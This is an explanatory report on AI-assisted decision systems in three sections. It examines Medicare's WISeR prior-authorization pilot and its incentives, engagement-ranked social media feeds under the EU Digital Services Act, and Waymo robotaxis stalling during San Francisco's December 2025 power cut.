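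A price cut doesn't stop anyone billing for treatment a patient didn't need, so there is still a reason to review requests. But the review mostly affects patients seeking treatments other than skin substitutes, the category where spending soared. In 2024, 1.1 million patients had a WISeR treatment, about 207,500 of them in the six pilot states. Of the 1.1 million, 86% had treatment for orthopaedic pain and only 9% had skin substitutes.

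### One request, step by step

Imagine a 74-year-old woman in Washington state whose doctor recommends a steroid injection for her back. Under the procedure in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), her request would go like this:

1. The clinic sends the request and her medical records to Virtix, either directly or through the contractor that handles ordinary Medicare claims in the region. The contractor's system also has to generate a tracking number, which can take 24 to 36 hours.
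2. Virtix checks that she is eligible and uses its software to compare her records with Medicare's published coverage rules. It may approve the request without a human review. An approval is valid for 120 days.
3. If the request appears to fail, a clinician must review it before Virtix can refuse. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
4. A refusal letter must give detailed reasons. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, add missing records, and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.
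5. If Virtix still refuses, the doctor can give the injection anyway and send Medicare the bill. The contractor will deny the claim, and the clinic or the patient can then appeal.

Medicare's formal appeals begin with a denied claim, so a clinic has to provide the treatment before anyone can appeal. The clinic must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare will probably not pay. If the patient can't risk the bill, the only option is to resubmit the request.

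The doctor may also treat the patient without submitting a request. The contractor then holds the claim and sends it to Virtix, which asks for the records and decides whether Medicare should pay. The clinic has 45 days to supply the records.

The software can approve requests but can't refuse them without a clinician. Cohere told reporters that its technology is "never used to deny care", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. But critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say that busy clinicians often defer to a computer's assessment, a habit known as automation bias. How much the clinician's review protects patients depends on things the company controls, such as how many cases each clinician must get through in a day and what the software shows them first.

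### What a company earns

Medicare pays the companies for refusals that stand. For each one, the guide gives this calculation:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The benchmark, an estimate of the spending averted, is Medicare's average payment in the state over the previous 12 months for a visit that included the treatment, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of claims for that treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the company doesn't earn money for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The payment rate is 25%, although critics have often quoted up to 20%. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for measures such as accuracy and timeliness. When the company reviews a bill after treatment, the actual amount saved replaces the benchmark.

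A company earns nothing for refusing a request if the doctor resubmits it within 120 days and wins approval. If an appeal succeeds after Medicare has paid the company, CMS takes the money back. Repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days count only once.

Suppose the benchmark for a treatment is $4,000, the discount is 3% and the company has the top quality score. A refusal that stands then earns $4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1 = $970. Suppose too that an approval by software costs the company $10 and each review by a clinician costs $60. (All of these are invented except the 25% and the top multiplier, though CMS uses 3% in its own illustration.)

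| What happens | Medicare pays the company | Review costs | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | $0 | $10 | −$10 |
| Correct refusal | $970 | $60 | $910 |
| Wrong refusal, never challenged | $970 | $60 | $910 |
| Wrong refusal, reversed on resubmission | $0 | $120 | −$120 |
| Wrong refusal, reversed on appeal | $970, then takes it back | $60 | −$60 |

The company earns the same $910 from a correct refusal as from a wrong one that nobody challenges. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the cost of handling resubmissions gives companies a reason to get the first decision right. It does give them a reason, but in this example the cost is $60, against a possible gain of $970. If doctors got a share s of the wrong refusals reversed by resubmitting, the company would earn an average of 910 × (1 − s) − 120 × s dollars from each wrong refusal. It loses $10 on a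 correct approval, so wrong refusals would pay better unless doctors got more than 89% of them reversed.

Doctors may not reach that level. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' *First-of-its-kind study* (2026) followed 460 patients at one private practice after their insurers refused to cover spine surgery, and 81% eventually had the operation, after an average delay of 16 days. The surgeons have an interest in the result, the study was not about WISeR, and some of the refusals may have been right when the insurers made them. But if doctors in the example got 81% of wrong refusals reversed, the company would still make an average of about $75 per wrong refusal.

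### How far the quality score deters wrong refusals

The quality multiplier is meant to discourage this. When CMS invited companies to apply, it called the adjustment "critical" for limiting bad incentives, but the multiplier can reduce a company's payments by at most a tenth. A company with 1,000 refusals that stand would receive $970,000 in a quarter with the top score and $873,000 with the lowest. At the lower rate, 112 more such refusals would make up the difference, and any beyond that would increase its income. The score also measures both accuracy and timeliness, so a company could be careless about one and lose less than the full tenth.

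CMS has stronger measures outside the formula. It can audit decisions, demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or end the contract, and the risk of losing $970,000 a quarter should worry a company much more than losing $97,000. For these measures to work, CMS has to find wrong refusals that no doctor or patient has contested. If auditors checked a random 5% of refusals and fined the company for each mistake, the fine would have to be about $18,400 to cancel the $920 advantage of a wrong, unchallenged refusal over a correct approval. A fine that large might push companies to approve doubtful requests, which would bring back some of the waste.

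A flat fee for each decision would remove the reward for refusing requests, but companies might then rush their reviews. The current terms also do little to prevent useless requests. CMS requires the companies to teach doctors the coverage rules and suggest better treatments, but a company earns nothing when a doctor learns not to make such requests.

None of this proves that a company has refused anyone for money, and some of the companies' conduct suggests otherwise. CMS lets companies exempt doctors from review once 90% of their requests are approved. Virtix Health exempts them at 80%, according to its *WISeR Model* page, which gives up some chances to refuse. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready, and it could earn nothing from those approvals. But both companies were struggling with the workload or the software,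 so generosity may not have been the main reason.

### Delays and refusals in 2026

The details about Innovaccer come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot. Innovaccer blamed changing requirements and too little time for testing, and said that automatic approval was "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start. EFF also found in the records a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. A doctor in Ohio described watching three patients cry while they waited to hear about a procedure for spinal fractures.

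CMS acted on some of this within the first three months, asking at least four of the six companies for information or corrective action plans, according to TechTarget's report on EFF's records. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), an alert from the law firm Parker Poe, describes one such case, in which CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix because it had missed the 72-hour limit.

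During the backlog, Innovaccer was getting 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails every weekday, far more than it had planned for, according to its slides for doctors on the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026) page. Of these, 70% were about the status of a request. Even when a company meets its three-day limit, the patient may wait longer for an answer, because the limit doesn't include the time the Medicare contractor may need to pass along the request and the decision, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

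Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told CBS News that he used to drive two and a half hours to the clinic each quarter for an injection in his spine. In February 2026 he arrived and learned that he needed approval. He had to come back about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving. *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* (Fu, 2026) describes Keith Magnuson, 83, who can barely walk 100 yards. The reviewers refused one component of his treatment, which he said effectively blocked the whole procedure. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre responsible for the pilot, said it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

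The figures on refusals are incomplete. EFF found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix had refused more than it approved. In Texas, reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's summary of a Washington Post report. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%.

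The two Texas figures can be read in two ways. If the first is the share approved before any doctor challenged a decision, then reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 refusals, or 58%. But Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, another law firm's summary, treats the physician's review as a check on the AI's decisions. In that case, some of the 22 requests may never have been refused, and the required clinician was checking the AI as CMS intended.

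CMS could clear this up by publishing its data. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked it for average and median waits, refusals and appeal rates in each state (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). According to *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's), the House members complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data. They also pointed to a 2018 inspector general's report on Medicare Advantage, where 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. That figure can't show how many unappealed refusals were also wrong.

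### Fewer treatments

The best evidence on how the pilot affected care came out in October 2026, in a research letter in the medical journal JAMA by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises it. Neprash and Barnett measured how the use of WISeR treatments changed between 2024–25 and the first half of 2026 in the six pilot states. To remove trends that all states share, they subtracted the change in the rest of the country over the same period.

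Spinal steroid injections fell by about 110 a month per pilot state (15%), and the other WISeR treatments by about 56 a month (19.5%). Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that treatments outside the pilot showed no significant change. This makes it hard to attribute the fall to something else happening in those states.

Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care "was wasteful or necessary". Some of it may just have been delayed, since an injection postponed from May to July would count as a reduction. The researchers also compared the pilot with ordinary Medicare, which mostly has no prior authorization, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorization itself.

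### Congress and the lawsuit

Opponents in Congress first challenged how CMS had set up the pilot. Federal agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and CMS had not treated WISeR as a rule. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that it was one (Congressional Record, 14 May 2026). One reason was that WISeR imposed new requirements on doctors in the six states, even though CMS describes prior authorization as optional. Doctors who skip it face a review after treatment instead, so GAO's description seems closer to what clinics experience.

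The decision gave Congress a fast way to repeal the pilot. On 20 May, Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Suzan DelBene and Greg Landsman, all Democrats, introduced resolutions to do so. The Senate could vote without the risk of a filibuster until 11 July, but repeal also needed House approval and the signature of the president, whose administration had created WISeR. On 9 June the House Appropriations Committee separately voted to bar CMS from spending money on the pilot, according to the National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The committee had adopted a similar ban in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. The pilot was still running in November 2026.

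EFF's narrower lawsuit, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), filed on 25 March, asks a court to make CMS hand over records but doesn't try to stop the pilot. EFF wanted the contracts, audits, and any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented facts. By November CMS had released about 1,800 pages. They cover contracts, payments and delays in detail, but EFF says important questions about the AI systems remain. Without fuller records, outside researchers can't work out how many refusals began with a mistake by the software.

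### If the AI applied every rule perfectly

If the software applied Medicare's coverage rules without error and the clinicians always followed it, wrong refusals would disappear, along with the extra income from them. That would be a big improvement and is a reason to keep working on the models, but some problems would remain.

The software reads medical records, which are only a proxy for the patient's condition. In the orthopaedic surgeons' study, insurers refused 30% of the 460 patients because nobody had documented six weeks of physical therapy. Some of them may well have done the exercises. Refusing such patients can be correct under the rules, and CMS allows WISeR companies to refuse requests with technical errors or insufficient documents. The company earns its $970 if the clinic never resubmits, but not if it phones the clinic, gets the missing page and approves the request.

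The rules could also be bad. CMS had planned to introduce local rules in January 2026 that would have sharply limited which skin substitutes Medicare covers, but it withdrew them in late December. Software that applied the rules perfectly would have followed whichever version was in force and could not have determined whether the withdrawal was wise. It also would not have prevented the high prices of earlier years, because the coverage rules govern what Medicare pays for, not how much it pays.

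If 15 of 100 requests don't meet the rules, a perfect reviewer stops those 15, but the other 85 patients also have to wait, and their clinics have to do the paperwork. Whether the savings justify this depends on priorities, and a taxpayer and someone with a bad back may reasonably disagree. It also depends on the treatment. In a June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF, officials listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services they might add later. Waiting a few days for a steroid injection is unpleasant, but waiting that long for cancer treatment could be dangerous, however accurate the software is.

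## Social media feeds and the European law on systemic risk

Smart Check and the WISeR reviewers dealt with one person's application at a time, whereas a social media feed selects posts for millions of people at once. Critics worry about the combined effect, such as growing hostility between political parties. The European Union legally requires the largest platforms to reduce such risks, and in 2026 it began fining companies that neglected this duty.

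### How a feed ranks posts

When somebody opens a feed, the platform's software gathers a pool of posts and predicts how likely this user is to react to each one in various ways. Platforms call these reactions engagement. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top. With three kinds of reaction, the sum is:

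score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost)

In this invented example, one post is a photograph of a reopened library and another calls a politician a traitor. A like always has a weight of 1 and a repost a weight of 2, but the weight of a reply changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(repost) | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 12% | 1% | 2% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
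| Accusation | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.15 |

At a reply weight of 10, the accusation scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.69, well above the library. The order flips at 1.4, so at a weight of 1 the library comes first.

If the predictions are exactly right, and 6% of such users would reply to the accusation, no improvement in the model's accuracy would move the accusation down the feed. It is at the top because somebody at the company decided that a reply was worth ten likes. The system does what its deployer asked, as does the feed that Mark built in Korinek and Balwit's example.

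### What engagement ranking selects

One defence of this method is that people react to what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested this claim in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed by asking the person about all of them in random order.

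The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18, which makes the defence look weak, at least for politics. Twitter's own tests had meanwhile found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer.

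An obvious fix is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest, and the resulting feed was less angry and hostile. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from losing tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with a bigger pool might do better.

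### Do feeds change what people think of each other?

Those ratings recorded how people felt right after reading a tweet, and the feeling may not last. Other researchers have looked for lasting changes, especially in affective polarisation, which is dislike of people in the other party rather than disagreement with its policies. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

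During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. This greatly changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms. It had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes, measured up to three months after the start. Related experiments limited reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists null results on polarisation for all of them.

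*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to interpret the chronological result cautiously. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

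People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative in some of their political views. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities than people who stayed on the chronological feed, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched it off. If so, researchers can't reliably measure an algorithm's effects by turning it off for people who have used it for years.

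The results for switching on come from only about 1,200 people, on one platform in one summer. Affective polarisation didn't change in either direction, which matches the Meta studies' finding.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reached a different result on X by leaving the algorithm on and moving particular posts. They had a language model check political posts for eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased treatment of political facts. They counted a post as polarising if it showed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

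The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants, and the researchers changed nothing in the first three days. An earlier version of the paper, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues' *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the details. A browser extension pushed the polarising posts far down one group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. This group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group. Another group saw 23% more of the posts and ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they couldn't tell how long the effect would last.

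In a longer test, Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which changed their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds together for up to six months around the same election. Two of the rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

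Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The rankings had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms.

The experiments' results conflict, even for the same platform. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation, while Piccardi and colleagues found that reordering posts in its algorithmic feed did. Both findings could be right, because a chronological feed can also be full of insults, and switching to one changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of content. But neither team tried both changes on the same people, so this explanation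 is only a plausible guess.

These experiments also can't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because each changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept writing posts for the old algorithm. Under a platform-wide change, angry posts would get less attention and people might write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect in that case.

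Making a feed less divisive can reduce use of a platform, but doesn't always. The alternative rankings cut active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. Jason Burton's online experiment suggested that simple changes to ranking can make beliefs more accurate and less polarised. He thinks regulation may be necessary because platforms may hesitate to make changes that put their business model at risk, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*.

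### Articles 34 and 35

The EU's Digital Services Act is a law on online platforms, separate from the EU AI Act. It puts its heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Two of its articles deal with what the law calls systemic risk. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as moving scrutiny from the content on a platform to the systems that distribute it.

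Article 34 requires each company to identify, analyse and assess, at least once a year, the risks that come from how its service works and how people use it. The law lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

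The assessment has to cover the company's ranking, moderation and advertising systems. Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, and lists changing the ranking as one option. Independent auditors have to check the company's compliance every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

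Neither article defines how much harm to civic discourse is too much or how to measure it. A company may keep weighting a reply ten times as heavily as a like if it can show that it has assessed and dealt with the consequences. The law leaves the company to turn the societal goal into something specific and lets the Commission reject the result.

### What companies wrote in their assessments

On 28 May 2026, the Commission fined a company over its risk assessment for the first time, ordering Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, to pay €200 million. Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own site, according to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln for DSA violations*. The assessment also did not adequately examine how Temu's recommendations and its payments to influencers could spread illegal products.

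The Commission had a testing organisation buy products on Temu. A very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts a child could choke on. In *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, Jahangir (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying risk assessments are "not box-ticking exercises". Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, which no longer reflected its systems.

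On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million. This decision rests on both articles. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* lists three faults in how the company assessed the risk of illegal goods. It hadn't realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload. It had overlooked its own recommendation and advertising systems, which were promoting illegal products. And it had relied on a single metric that didn't measure whether illegal listings appeared on the site or reappeared in altered form.

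The failures under Article 35 were practical. Illegal listings stayed online for weeks after someone flagged them, and sellers whom AliExpress had penalised kept trading. Sellers could also avoid product checks by listing an item in the wrong category, because too few staff were verifying categories. Better software might have caught some of these listings, but it would have done less about penalties that the company didn't enforce. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW.

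On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Some of the advertisements used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures and falsely present them as having profited from an investment. Meta had identified the risk in its first annual report, and the risk remained largely unchanged through the fourth.

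A stricter image generator would have stopped some of these fakes, but the Commission's suggested remedies mostly concern how Meta sells and polices advertising. They include verifying advertisers' identities, making it easier for users to report scams, and warning banks about suspicious content. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides.

### The fine that rests on narrower duties

The best-known penalty under the Digital Services Act is the €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, the first under the law. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) traces the fine to three duties outside Articles 34 and 35. X had misled users by selling blue "verified" checkmarks (Article 25), failed to provide a usable archive of its advertisements (Article 39), and restricted researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)).

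Investigators can directly check whether a platform has met duties like these. For example, the Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each account that applied for a checkmark. Investigators could not use a similar calculation to determine whether X's ranking had damaged civic discourse.

The fines against Temu and AliExpress did apply the broad duties, but to risks that are unusually easy to define. Other EU laws already specify what makes a charger unsafe, so the Commission could buy some and count the failures. Scams are also illegal. Neither fine required a judgement about what healthy political debate looks like. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes how the Commission's work on risk assessments has also extended to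 children's safety and addictive design. Harms in these areas are harder to define than an unsafe charger.

### What an auditor could test

An auditor can check many things without an agreed measure of harm. Mondaq advises companies to find out whether penalised sellers have really left the platform and whether category checks happen before a listing goes live. An auditor could make the same checks and also compare the number of moderators with the number of reports they receive.

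Polarisation is much harder to audit. Stray and colleagues found a change of 0.027 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small in a simple comparison of two groups would take about 21,500 people in each group, assuming the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Surveying the same people before and after, as they did, reduces the number. Meta could easily run a test that large on its own users, but an auditor who only reads Meta's description of its ranking couldn't tell whether the company had reduced polarisation a little or done nothing.

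### Vague goals or fixed targets

Critics of such open-ended duties worry that companies may write long reports that change nothing, or that officials may use the vagueness to put pressure on political speech.

The first worry has plenty of support. Temu filled its assessment with general facts about its industry, and Meta, if the preliminary finding holds, reported the same risk four times. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its case against AliExpress in March 2024 and fined the company 28 months later. It opened the Meta proceedings in April 2024. A company that expects to wait more than two years for a decision may find it cheaper to write a weak report.

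The evidence for the second worry is thinner so far. The Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released the X decision in January 2026, amid accusations that the EU was censoring speech. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) dismisses these accusations as disinformation. The decision supports this view, since it concerns selling checkmarks and blocking researchers, which are not opinions. But the Commission had not published the decision, and cited the companies' commercial interests when Alaphilippe's organisation asked why. Keeping the decision secret makes it harder for the Commission to show that it isn't policing opinions.

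The risk would become serious if the Commission applied Articles 34 and 35 to a political feed. If it ordered X to stop its algorithm from moving users to the right, based on the results of Gauthier and colleagues, some people would see a fair correction and others would see a government suppressing one side shortly before an election. The ranking used by Piccardi and colleagues raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which posts treat political facts in a biased way. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship. Still, few people would scroll far enough to see the posts it moved down. Leaving the feed alone isn't neutral either, because the company then makes the political choice by itself.

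X made a milder form of the complaint, arguing that it needed more guidelines before the Commission could enforce the law. The Commission replied that the law was enforceable as it stood. Clearer rules would help honest companies, and a numerical target would be the clearest rule, but companies could meet the target without achieving the goal behind it.

If the law required marketplaces to remove 1,000 illegal listings a month, a marketplace could meet the target every month while the same sellers put 950 of them back with new photographs, leaving the site barely any safer. AliExpress's single metric had a similar weakness. For feeds, a regulator might set a limit on hostile political posts. The simulated feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated wishes would have scored well on that measure, mainly because it showed people less criticism of their own side. A platform could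 score even better by hiding politics altogether, including the news people need in order to vote.

The argument against fixed targets is strong when the company knows the measure in advance and can adjust to it, but weaker when the company doesn't control the test. Temu couldn't have known which chargers the testers would buy, so its only reliable way to pass was to sell safer chargers. The equivalent for a feed would be an experiment run by outsiders, with a control group and several measures of harm. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues ran such experiments without the platforms' help, but their browser extensions only worked on desktop computers and missed what people read on their phones. To go further, researchers need access to the platforms' data. The narrow duty to provide some of it, which X broke, may therefore do a lot to make the broad duties enforceable.

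## Robotaxis in San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless taxis stopped in the streets, some of them in the way of fire engines. Their operator, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. City dispatchers logged some of the harm to the minute, whereas polarisation caused by a social media feed is hard to detect even in studies with thousands of volunteers.

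### The afternoon and evening

The power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, and affected nearly a third of the city. The two most detailed accounts come from parties with opposing interests. On 30 January, Waymo (2026) answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency (SFMTA) manages the city's streets and its public transport service, Muni.

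Together the two filings give this sequence:

- **Noon:** Some signals go dark. By Waymo's account, its cars have no notable trouble for the next few hours.
- **2:20 pm:** Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They have to move it so that other units can get in.
- **3 pm:** Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency services.
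- **5 pm:** The cars' requests for remote help begin to far exceed the usual number.
- **5:14 pm:** An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 pm:** Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrives within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocks another. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with the company.
- **5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends its service.
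- **6 to 8 pm:** The city receives more reports of obstructing cars than at any other time that day.

Mayor Daniel Lurie had meanwhile texted Waymo's chief executive about the car near Grant Avenue, and he kept sending locations for the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company recorded as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority. The SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is for stops, and many cars stopped more than once.

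Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stop happened at a dark signal, most crossings went well. But Waymo hasn't published how long the stops lasted, only that each lasted at least two minutes, and a car that blocks a street for three minutes does much less harm than one that blocks it for forty.

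SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo car blocked a Muni vehicle, once for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. SFMTA believes it undercounted the incidents because its staff were busy, but acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut. It doesn't attribute any death or injury to the delays.

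### How a dark traffic light stopped a car

Waymo's explanation has five steps:

1. A car that meets a dark signal treats it as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and they cross in turn.
2. If the car is uncertain, it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go.
3. The car waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.
4. That evening, so many cars asked at once that the assistants fell behind.
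5. The waiting cars stood at intersections and added to the traffic jams.

Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. An invented example shows why it could fail in a large one. Suppose each moving car in the dark area asks for confirmation once every ten minutes on average, and ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute, enough for at most 200 moving cars.

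| Cars in the dark area | Requests answered per minute | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 300 | 20 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 600 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |

With 300 cars, requests at first arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. The queue grows until 100 cars are waiting, because the other 200 then send only 20 requests a minute. Above 200 cars, each car that Waymo adds means one more car standing still. With N cars, the wait in minutes is:

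wait = (N − 200) / 20

Every car in the table follows the same rule. An engineer who tested one of them at a dark intersection would see it pause for half a minute, a small price for avoiding a collision. At 600 cars, the same caution leaves two thirds of the fleet standing in the road. (Researchers have produced comparable failures among AI systems in the laboratory.)

The real jam was probably harder to clear than this. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent. The emergency hotline also slowed down, which Waymo blamed on the same surge of requests.

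Better software in the cars would have helped a great deal. If the cars in the example sent half as many requests for help, ten assistants could keep 400 of them moving, and a fleet of 300 would have almost no queue. But hiring ten more assistants would have the same effect, as would keeping the fleet below 200. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

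The best rule for a car also depends on the rest of the fleet. Frequent requests for help make sense for a lone car but are a bad policy for one of 600, and a car can't detect which situation it is in unless the company sends it that information.

The queue explains only part of what went wrong. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the surge, and the surge didn't force Waymo to keep accepting passengers until 5:55. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers later told the city that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that they hadn't wanted to cancel trips in progress. Cancelling those trips would have harmed passengers by leaving them in a blacked-out neighbourhood, but Waymo could have refused new trips earlier and still finished those under way.

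### The crash record

In March 2026, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the power cut. Waymo's representative began with the company's safety record, saying its cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in the city than human drivers.

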